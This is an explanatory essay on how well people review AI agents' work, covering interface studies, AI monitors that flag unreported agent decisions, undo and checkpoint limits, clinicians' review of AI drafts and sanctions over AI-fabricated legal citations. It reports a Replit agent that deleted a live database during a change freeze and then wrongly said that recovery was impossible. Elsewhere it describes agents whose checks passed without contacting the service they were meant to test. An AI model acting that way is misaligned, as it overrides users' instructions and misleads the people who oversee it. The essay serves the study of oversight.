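For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising parts into a new interface. It kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

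Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. Only one breakdown of those totals fits the averages they report for the separate groups of answers.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
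| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not improve the hit rate, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. Participants were faster when they caught an error and more confident when they missed one.

### How much can twelve people show?

The researchers express these differences as *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a small reduction because small samples tend to exaggerate it. For the time participants took when they caught an error, the spread was about 62 seconds and the reduction about 3 percent:

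g = (230 − 271) ÷ 62 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means that the new interface was faster. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels are based on the size of the difference relative to the spread, so they don't show whether the difference matters. Here, a "medium" effect is 41 seconds.

| Outcome | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
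| Accuracy overall | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, which is too wide to show whether the interface helps people judge answers. Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 54 to 70 percent with reasonable reliability would take roughly 140 wrong answers per display, and the study had 24.

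The evidence for a rise in false confidence is too weak to base a policy on, although it looks more solid because its interval excludes zero. The interval only just does so, and those for the other eight reported effects all include zero. The calculation also treats the 22 ratings behind it as if each came from a different person, when some participants must have supplied more than one.

Samples this small are better at showing *how* people go wrong, since a dozen people explaining their mistakes can reveal a pattern whose frequency a later study can measure. The third study may also have understated how much a good display can help, because many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which works equally well with any trace. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

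### Why a sensible process makes a wrong answer convincing

When participants in the second study explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that he or she might have done the same. Others noted that the agent had visited the right website or followed its plan.

Those observations were often true, but they would also have been true if the answer had been right. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95 percent of the right answers and 85 percent of the wrong ones. Someone who sees a reasonable process should then raise her estimate that the answer is right from 50 percent to about 53 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85)). If she feels much surer than that, she is overestimating how strongly the process supports the answer.

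An agent's mistakes tend to be in the details of a step, such as which box it ticked on a booking form. A summary like "Looked up ticket prices" doesn't show whether the agent did the lookup correctly. The flowchart left out most of those details, which may be why participants did worst with it. A flowchart can still reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required.

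Supporting evidence reassured people in much the same way. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was evidence for every criterion they could think of, but that didn't help with criteria they hadn't thought of. In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, which can be correct even when the ticket price is wrong, and missed an error elsewhere.

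The ticks in the new interface could mislead people too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence, which seems likely. An interface that generated the annotations automatically would have the same weakness unless something other than the agent checked the requirements.

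Leaving out the process has drawbacks too. Participants also used it to find errors, and several felt lost when the specification listed conclusions without explaining how they were connected.

### Choices that leave no mark in the trace

A trace lists only the actions an agent took, so it doesn't show reviewers what the agent didn't do. The aquarium's website has a box that visitors tick to get the price for Washington residents. The agent never ticked it, so the trace had no line for a reviewer to question. A trace also doesn't show the better website that an agent never visited. Participants in the second and third studies wanted to know more about what the agent hadn't done or hadn't found.

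In other cases the trace contains the agent's choice but doesn't mark it as one. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records before it analyses a dataset. The code that does this is in the log, but it may look like routine cleaning. If poorer households leave more questions blank, the results will describe a richer population than the user had in mind. The choice could be defensible, but the user would still want to make it, or at least hear about it.

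Sun and colleagues built a set of tests for AI monitors, models that read an agent's work and point out decisions that a person should verify. For one test, they took 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided, and cut each session just before the objection. A monitor had to find the decision and the one or two passages in the session that were evidence for it. In one session, the agent's clean-up put at risk saved data that the user wanted to keep.

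The eight models tested cited at least one of the right passages in 34 to 55 of the 100 sessions when working from the raw record. The average for three of the models fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of the sessions to 42 percent in the longest third. When a program first grouped the record into related requests, actions and responses, the eight models cited at least one right passage in 37 to 61 sessions.

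The test included only sessions in which a user had complained, so we can't infer how often agents make such choices. It was also limited to cases where the evidence was already in the record, which would probably exclude a case like the unticked box. And the monitors were AI models, which may miss different things than people do. Still, the test suggests that a reader can go through all of a complete record and miss the decision that matters.

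Another test used 500 changes planted in software projects, five per project. Each change made the program behave differently from its documentation. The project's existing tests still passed, so a developer who relied on them would have no reason to look for the change. One change made a score count similar meanings instead of exact matches, so the same number now meant something else.

The researchers also added their monitor to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, examples derived from the validation data (the material reserved for testing a model) had leaked into the training data and produced an apparent improvement. In another, a check of an outside service passed because the program reused a saved response and never contacted the service. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the monitor and in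 none without it. These cases show that a user who reads only the agent's report may not learn about the decision that undermines it, though five chosen cases can't establish a success rate.

### Are the records just badly arranged?

One reply is that people can hardly be expected to find anything in a list of several hundred events. Reviewers usually start from a result and want to know what supports it, but a log lists events in the order they happened and gives them all the same weight. On this view, the remedy is to rearrange the record.

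*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that runs alongside an agent and builds a layered diagram of the session.

1. It copies the session's transcript and sorts it by fixed rules into messages, commands, results and other records.
2. It groups records that belong together, such as a command and its output, into units of evidence. Files, tables and plots get units of their own.
3. It groups those units into phases of the work, such as inspecting the data, carrying out the analysis, validating the result and making a claim.
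4. It joins the units and phases with labelled links. A link can record, for example, that a command *uses* a file or *produces* a table, that a test has *checked* a change, or that a finding *supports* a claim.

The reviewer can then start from a claim and work backwards. In the first of two demonstrations, an agent analysed air-quality measurements and reported how pollution varies over the day. The links lead from that claim to the report, the hourly table and the plot, then to the script that produced them, its failed first run and the repair. The reviewer can open the original record at each point.

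The second demonstration is more impressive. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library, and mentioned one passing test run in its final message. The diagram shows two. The first covered the function's ordinary behaviour. The agent then noticed that it hadn't dealt with missing nodes, added a safeguard and tested that separately. The diagram lets a reviewer see which test covers which part of the work, which would take a while to piece together from the transcript.

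Kim and colleagues did not test LEDGER on human reviewers. Their two demonstrations show that someone could trace a claim to its evidence, but they don't measure errors found or time saved. An AI model also does the grouping and draws the links. Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records available. But checking the diagram against those records adds to the reviewer's work, and a reviewer who skips that check may accept a "supports" link as readily as participants accepted a green tick.

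The experiments with people give the reply only limited support. The new interface in the third Microsoft study also linked conclusions to evidence, but participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with it and 13 of 24 without it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues on approving an agent's requests, volunteers did much better when they saw the history behind a request, but organizing that history by its consequences improved their results little beyond what chance could explain. Better arrangement may still help, but both results fit better with the idea that people mainly need information the ordinary display leaves out.

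A diagram that starts from the agent's claims also may not show choices the agent never mentioned. If the agent reports how much the family would save on aquarium tickets, a reviewer can follow the links back to the prices it used, but she would still have to know on her own that residents pay a different price.

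## Does being able to undo a change lead people to correct it?

If reviewers can undo an agent's changes with one click, they might correct more of the errors they find. They might also check less carefully beforehand, because mistakes seem easy to reverse. Which is more likely depends partly on what the undo features can restore.

### What a checkpoint restores

Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can pick a prompt from a list and restore the files, the conversation or both to that point. It keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session. By default it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

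Going back to a checkpoint undoes everything done after it. In an example from Anthropic, a first prompt reorganizes a file and a second adds tests. Going back to the second checkpoint removes only the tests, and going back to the first removes both changes. The user can't use a checkpoint to undo the reorganization and keep the tests.

They also miss some changes. Claude Code tracks edits it makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands it runs. Rewinding also doesn't undo most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent delegates work to), and it usually doesn't undo changes the user made in another program. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control, such as Git, for permanent history. Git stores each saved set of changes as a *commit*, and a developer can reverse an old commit while keeping later ones, as long as they didn't change the same lines.

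OpenDev, another coding agent, saves a snapshot to a hidden Git repository at every step that modifies files, so the user can undo one step at a time instead of one prompt at a time (*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, 2026).

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: reverting what the agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the field and finds the third kind rarer still. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to tell users when undo isn't possible and offer the closest alternative, such as a follow-up email.

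Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed version or acted on it. A log may meet only the first condition. For example, if an agent posts a customer's address in public, people who read it may still remember it after the post is deleted.

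Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions that read a file or send a message. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115, or 57 percent, as irreversible. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8 percent of tool calls appeared irreversible. The two figures are compatible because agents can use harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones, and because Waghmare and Sufi usually label a tool by the broadest effect it can have. Their labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

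### What has to happen before undo corrects anything

Even when a checkpoint covers the bad change, undo corrects an error only if someone notices it while the earlier version still exists. That person must also be able to tell which change caused the error, or at least when things were last right, and to reverse it without losing good work done since.

The treasurer who discovers in December that the heating money has run out does not meet the second condition if the only saved version was a 30-day snapshot. Even if somebody kept an older copy of the workbook, restoring it would erase a year of other people's changes.

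Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undoing an agent's edit also erases changes made after it. They applied an agent's edit to a small text file, added someone else's edit, and then tried to undo the agent's. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's edit, preserved later work in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

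In their other tests, trying to undo an agent's change removed someone else's work. In Git, a command that steps back one commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the starting state would have passed. These tests were scripted and used artificial data, so they show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often.

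The position of the checkpoint matters too. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a software library for astronomy, build a catalogue of images, and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue step with a wrong setting and overwrote the six files. When the agent carried on from there, it made new broken files whose contents didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but lost the finished repairs. Only returning to the checkpoint just before the catalogue step kept both the repairs and the original files. The case shows the value of a well-placed checkpoint, but because an agent did the rewinding, it doesn't show whether a person would have used that checkpoint.

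### An error found after ten later edits

Suppose the charity's heating total is right until Monday, when the agent tidies the formulas and leaves out December. The manager then makes ten edits of her own, such as adding a grant and changing a salary. On Friday the treasurer says the heating total looks too low.

She could restore Monday morning's version, which takes a minute, and then redo her ten edits at about four minutes each. Or she could find the faulty formula, extend it to December and check the totals that depend on it, which takes perhaps 12 minutes. With *n* later edits:

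cost of undoing = 1 + 4*n* minutes

cost of repairing = 12 minutes

If she has made ten edits since the error, undoing takes 41 minutes. It is the faster choice only if she has made two edits or fewer. Its main advantage is that she only has to find a version from before the mistake, rather than the exact mistake.

Redoing work can also introduce new errors. A person who makes a mistake in one edit out of fifty has about an 18 percent chance of making at least one in ten edits (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

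The mistake can also become harder to fix. Leaving out December made the charity look £900 better off than it was, and she may have allocated that money to a laptop in one of her ten edits. If so, even after undoing the change or correcting the formula, she would still have to work out whether the charity can afford the laptop.

### Easier correction or less checking?

If changes are easy to undo, people might correct more of the errors they suspect, because they can try a fix without fear of making things worse. But they might also accept work they haven't read, because they expect to deal with any problems later.

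Designers built undo partly to make users less cautious. *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design* presents the undo key of an early text editor as a remedy for users who had become "overly timid and cautious" because they feared making a mistake they couldn't reverse.

Evidence for parts of both hypotheses comes from experiments that did not involve AI. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) made it harder to undo moves in a puzzle but changed nothing else. People planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. This suggests that people think less before they act when undoing is easy.

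In *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, participants connected cities on a map with a limited budget for roads. Those who could undo their decisions planned less thoroughly at first, but then improved their routes by reversing decisions and ended with better results. Most reversals corrected errors. But in a similar task in *Undoing in human planning*, participants varied greatly in how often they used undo.

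The map task lets people see when they are on the wrong track, which an AI's output often doesn't. A player can see on the map that the budget is running out with several cities still unconnected. The manager's heating total, however, looks just as plausible when December is missing.

Suppose that without undo, people catch 60 percent of errors before they accept the work and none afterwards. With undo they relax, and catch only 40 percent beforehand. To catch as many errors overall as they did without undo, they have to find a third of the remaining ones later (0.40 + 0.60 × ⅓ = 0.60). That seems easy when an error breaks a web page, but quite hard when it makes a total slightly too low. So undo probably helps people catch conspicuous errors, but could cause them to miss more hidden ones.

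People may also be reluctant to use undo. In *The Cost of Efficiency*, an Association for Psychological Science interview about their research, Kristine Cho and Clayton Critcher discuss experiments in which people resisted a quicker route if it meant deleting part of what they had done. It is unclear whether people feel the same about deleting an agent's work, which took them less effort. Undo can also feel more helpful than it is. In *Just Undo It* (2024), a study of undo in virtual reality, participants felt more successful with the feature but didn't consistently perform better.

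### What is known about undo in AI tools

Direct evidence is missing. No published experiment appears to have compared the errors left when people use the same AI agent with and without undo. There also seems to be no published count of how often users of coding agents rewind. The paper on OpenDev says that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations, but it gives no figures.

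The closest usage data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. Users' commits retained 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote, and users deleted about 30 percent. But a deletion may not be a correction, since users may delete working code because they have changed their minds. The figures also don't separate rewinding from deleting by hand.

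Users also often asked for repairs. An AI model classified the messages in the Claude Code sessions, and by its labels, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. When agents overwrote their own code, it was usually because a user had objected and asked for a new version. This fits the heating example, where fixing the current version is often easier than going back.

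In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, a larger share of its code (65.0 percent) survived. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean that the code suited the task better or that users checked it less closely. Less checking would fit the pessimistic hypothesis, but the study didn't compare these users with people who couldn't undo changes.

Two other findings are also only suggestive. Most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they would grant requests more readily in an isolated environment, where mistakes do less damage. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the revert rate held steady, but that rate doesn't include faults that nobody noticed.

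### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building and running software, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, he was then told that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that all earlier versions were gone. He later wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

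Fortune (2025) attributes the false claim to the agent and reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which doesn't quite match his own post. Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the case, says Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and ran the rollback. Either way, the data was recoverable while he believed it was lost.

Lemkin had little trouble detecting this error, and he could reverse it with a rollback. He nearly didn't, because the agent that caused the damage had given him false information about rollbacks. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's own guide, a rollback included database changes. Someone who trusted the agent might have spent days rebuilding the data, or given up. If they had kept working in the meantime, they would have lost that work too in a later rollback, which, according to the guide, discards everything after the checkpoint.

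The opposite mistake is also possible. A Claude Code user who thinks that rewinding restores everything may let the agent run a shell command that deletes files, then find that the checkpoint doesn't cover them. Such limits are hard to guess from a button's name. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed browser tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text in a richer editor.

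Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most useful, because it doesn't require the user to know anything about recovery.

### What Wikipedia adds to its open history

Wikipedia is the best-known case in which an open history leads to correction. The site stores earlier versions of each article, and almost any reader can compare them and restore an old one. Waubonsee library's *This Machine Kills Trolls* quotes an account in which bad edits disappear within minutes, if not seconds. The account dates from when Wikipedia had nearly 700 million edits.

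The history alone wouldn't achieve this. Editors can keep a *watchlist*, which shows them recent changes to articles they care about. Volunteers called patrollers spend hours checking new edits across the site, using software that picks out suspicious ones. Bots revert the most obvious vandalism without waiting for a person. All three either bring bad edits to someone's attention or make that unnecessary, which a stored history doesn't do.

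*When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examined what happened on the English-language Wikipedia when ClueBot NG, one of its busiest anti-vandalism bots, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. People could still see a page's history and revert edits, but edits took almost twice as long to be reverted. At first, a smaller share of the edits from those periods was reverted, though other editors and bots eventually dealt with them.

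This evidence is old and comes from one website, and the outages were not randomly assigned. Still, it comes close to the experiment one would want, because the ability to undo stayed the same while detection got worse. It suggests that detection largely determined how fast errors disappeared, and that other reviewers could make up for a missing bot given enough time.

Bad changes are harder to catch in a small office than on Wikipedia. Much of what Wikipedia's patrollers remove is profanity or gibberish, which anyone can recognize, while an agent's wrong formula looks like a right one. Wikipedia also has many volunteers who choose to patrol. The charity could easily copy parts of Wikipedia's system, for instance by sending the treasurer every change to a total and running a program that flags any yearly formula that covers fewer than twelve months.

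Patrolling can also drive away good contributors. Halfaker et al. found that Wikipedia's restrictive quality control and its tools for rejecting edits were key causes of a decline in the number of newcomers who stayed. A revert takes one click whether the edit was good or bad, so patrollers who count only the vandalism they remove will overlook the good edits they also remove.

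## Do doctors and lawyers correct the drafts that AI writes for them?

Reverting to an earlier version doesn't help once a patient has read a message or a judge has read a brief. Doctors and lawyers are also personally responsible for what they send under their own names. A doctor's mistake can lead to a malpractice suit, and a court can fine or suspend a lawyer. If responsibility for a text were enough to make people check it properly, we would expect doctors and lawyers to check their AI drafts properly.

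More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. When a patient writes through a *portal*, the clinic's secure website, the software drafts a reply that the doctor can send, edit or ignore.

### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* comes close to a seeded-error test of these drafts. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors.

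One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

For each of the four drafts, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not fully address the error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply containing a mistake.

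Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited. By subtraction, another four to eight edited it but left the mistake in. A hospital that judged review by edit distance would have credited these physicians for their changes.

In a survey after the task, 18 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 15 that they were safe to use and 14 that they were accurate. At least 17 of the 18 who trusted the drafts had therefore just sent a draft with a mistake in it. Their answers were still understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no such errors and the physicians could only mark the AI down for errors they had noticed in the other four.

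The sample was small. Five of the 20 physicians caught the error, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent. All of them worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. They may also have been less careful than they are at work, because no real child was waiting for an answer.

On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation contained errors. If real drafts contain errors less often, the prevalence effect should make doctors miss a larger share of the errors. Biro and colleagues suspect that even there, the many correct drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

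### What a hospital's audit log can and can't measure

In practice, clinicians don't use most of the replies that AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts overall, and use rose from 12 to 20 percent after changes to the prompts that told the AI how to write.

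The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that staff never answered. The 19.4 percent is therefore presumably a share of the messages they did answer, which would mean they used only about 4 of every 100 drafts.

These figures come from the health system's audit logs, which hospitals keep mainly to track who opened or changed a patient's record. The researchers used them to measure how often staff used the drafts, how many steps they took in the inbox and how long replies took. Turnaround was 6.76 percent faster with drafts, although staff took slightly more steps. Because the records already existed, staff couldn't have been more careful just because they were being studied. But the researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether the drafts were right.

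Doctors can use few of the AI's drafts and still miss many of the errors in those they use, because deciding whether to use a draft is separate from checking it for errors. Suppose the doctors at a clinic answer 1,000 messages and use the AI's draft for 194 of them. If 1 draft in 20 contains a serious error, they will work from about 10 faulty drafts. If they miss two thirds of the errors, as in the simulation, six or seven patients will get a faulty reply. If they had used all 1,000 drafts, about 33 patients would have got one. Ignoring drafts therefore protects patients, even when doctors are bad at reviewing the ones they use.

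This calculation assumes doctors choose drafts without regard to accuracy. If they mostly ignore the wrong ones, fewer errors will get through. But the New York researchers' analysis of the texts suggests style matters too. Staff preferred concise, informative drafts. Physicians liked shorter drafts and clinical support staff liked more empathetic ones, so a brief, kind reply about a stomach virus could easily appeal to both groups.

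*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. These clinicians seem more careful than the physicians in the simulation, over a third of whom sent faulty drafts unedited. However, the live drafts may have needed more work on length and tone.

Some edits clearly matter. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft attributed the nausea to the medication and mentioned her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

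### Who removed the errors from dictated notes?

The most encouraging figures on review concern clinical notes, the records that doctors keep of visits, operations and hospital stays. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on software that turns speech into notes, mainly for dentists, and reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. These figures may not describe doctors correcting the work of a modern AI system.

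The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that physicians at two US health care organizations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software typed each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared all three versions with the original recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how somebody interpreted the note, and so affect the patient's care.

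| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists, who edit for a living and work from the recording, made most of the corrections. Of the 447 errors that disappeared between the first version and the last, 427 disappeared at the transcriptionists' stage and 20 at the physicians'.

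The physicians halved the number of clinically significant errors that specialists had left behind, but some physicians can't have read very closely. When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, she leaves a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Noticing these marks takes no medical judgement, yet sixteen signed notes still contained them, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

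Zhou and colleagues also report a median "physician review time" of almost 24 hours, with a range of 0 minutes to 146 days. This time runs from when the physician gets the note back to when they sign it, so it mostly measures how long notes waited.

AI *scribes* listen to a visit and write the note, and the clinician is usually the only person who edits it. If the physicians in the 2016 study had received the software's raw text and removed the same share of errors, about 240 of the 468 errors would have remained. They would probably have done better, because many of the software's errors were absurd, such as "cereal" for "serial".

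Generative AI writes fluently, so its mistakes stand out less, and O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note may get less scrutiny than a rough one. They give no before-and-after figure for AI-written notes comparable to the one for dictation. The fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in dictation is good evidence that review can work when a specialist edits first, but it doesn't show how well a doctor alone corrects an AI scribe's note.

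### Why omissions are harder to catch

One error in the dictation study remained in the signed note. A physician had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", which means as needed. The software dropped the PRN, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The note looked complete because it gave a drug, a dose, an interval and a reason, but the prescription was now for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

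An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because it gives the reader nothing to compare with what she knows. A doctor who reads that a patient smokes may remember that he doesn't, but if the note leaves out his penicillin allergy, she has to think of it unprompted.

A doctor can find invented statements by checking where each sentence in the note came from, but to find omissions she has to go through the whole conversation and check whether each point made it into the note, which takes much longer. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which isn't enough time to replay a 15-minute visit. Some products also delete the recording and the transcript to protect patients' privacy, so the doctor can check the note only against her memory.

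O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes, and omissions affecting 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. The invented sentences could have changed the diagnosis or treatment 44 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for the omissions. In one comparison, clinicians omitted more than the AI did, although they invented less. The difficulty of spotting omissions is therefore a reason to review drafts differently, but not necessarily to write every note by hand.

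Evidence on how much harder omissions are to catch than other errors is modest. In the dictation study, dropped words fell by 24 percent between the transcriptionists' versions and the signed notes, while all other errors fell by 32 percent. The gap is small and could be due to chance, because errors cluster in certain notes. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, five physicians caught the ketoacidosis omission and at most seven caught any one of the other errors, a difference too small to mean much.

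A draft reply to a patient may omit something the patient never brought up. The woman with nausea hadn't mentioned pregnancy, so a physician who checked the draft only against her message would have found nothing wrong. The physician who asked about it must have considered what else could cause nausea in a woman of 32.

### Invented cases in signed court filings

Lawyers can often check AI drafts more easily than doctors can. A lawyer can look up a cited decision to see whether it exists and search its text for a quotation. Yet lawyers keep filing briefs that cite decisions no court ever made. Chatbots easily invent such decisions because legal citations all follow the same format.

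The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The worldwide total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

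Most of the US cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 587 that involved lawyers, including 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

In a 2026 personal injury case in Louisiana, a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), he said that a law clerk had found fabricated quotations in the first draft. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it because he believed it was accurate.

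Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the decisions the brief cited or misrepresented them. On 18 May he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. He still granted part of the motion despite the false quotations.

The clerk had noticed the errors, opened the sources and detected the fakes. The lawyer then failed to correct the errors, even though he knew by then that Claude had invented quotations in this document. He asked Claude to fix them and got a new draft, which also needed review.

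Even the threat of punishment doesn't reliably make a lawyer check an AI's draft. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), an account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and both his explanation and his next brief contained another false citation. He told the court that he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

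Having more lawyers sign a brief may not help either. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports a Kansas case in which one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed them without checking, perhaps because each assumed that someone else had checked. The judge fined the four a total of $12,000.

Courts also can't always rely on what lawyers say about their own checking habits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a New York judge's order about a lawyer who filed two briefs with invented citations. She swore that she manually compares citations with the original sources. The judge concluded that this was obviously false for these briefs, because such a check would have exposed each fake immediately.

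### Why 2,184 cases don't give an error rate

Charlotin's database includes a filing only if it contained false material, somebody noticed, and the court discussed it in more than a passing reference. It therefore leaves out lawyers who found and deleted invented decisions while reviewing a draft, as well as lawyers who filed invented decisions that nobody looked up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

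Calculating an error rate also requires the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody knows. The 361 known cases would be 0.7 percent of these filings if US lawyers made 50,000 of them in roughly the first nine months of 2026, and 0.007 percent if they made 5 million. Either figure would be a minimum, because the known cases exclude fakes that nobody found.

For the same reason, the rise from 712 cases to 2,184 doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless. More of them may be using AI, or judges and opposing lawyers may have started to check every citation. Charlotin also accepts suggestions from the public, so the count depends partly on how many people send him cases.

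Even counts of reported cases differ. According to UNC Law Library, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases in early June 2026. At that time, the legal research service Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions, and its competitor Westlaw to 797.

The database is probably also skewed towards errors that are easy to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were citations of decisions that don't exist and 26 percent misrepresented real ones. Misrepresentations presumably go unnoticed more often, because proving one requires reading and understanding the decision, while anyone can check in a minute whether a decision exists.

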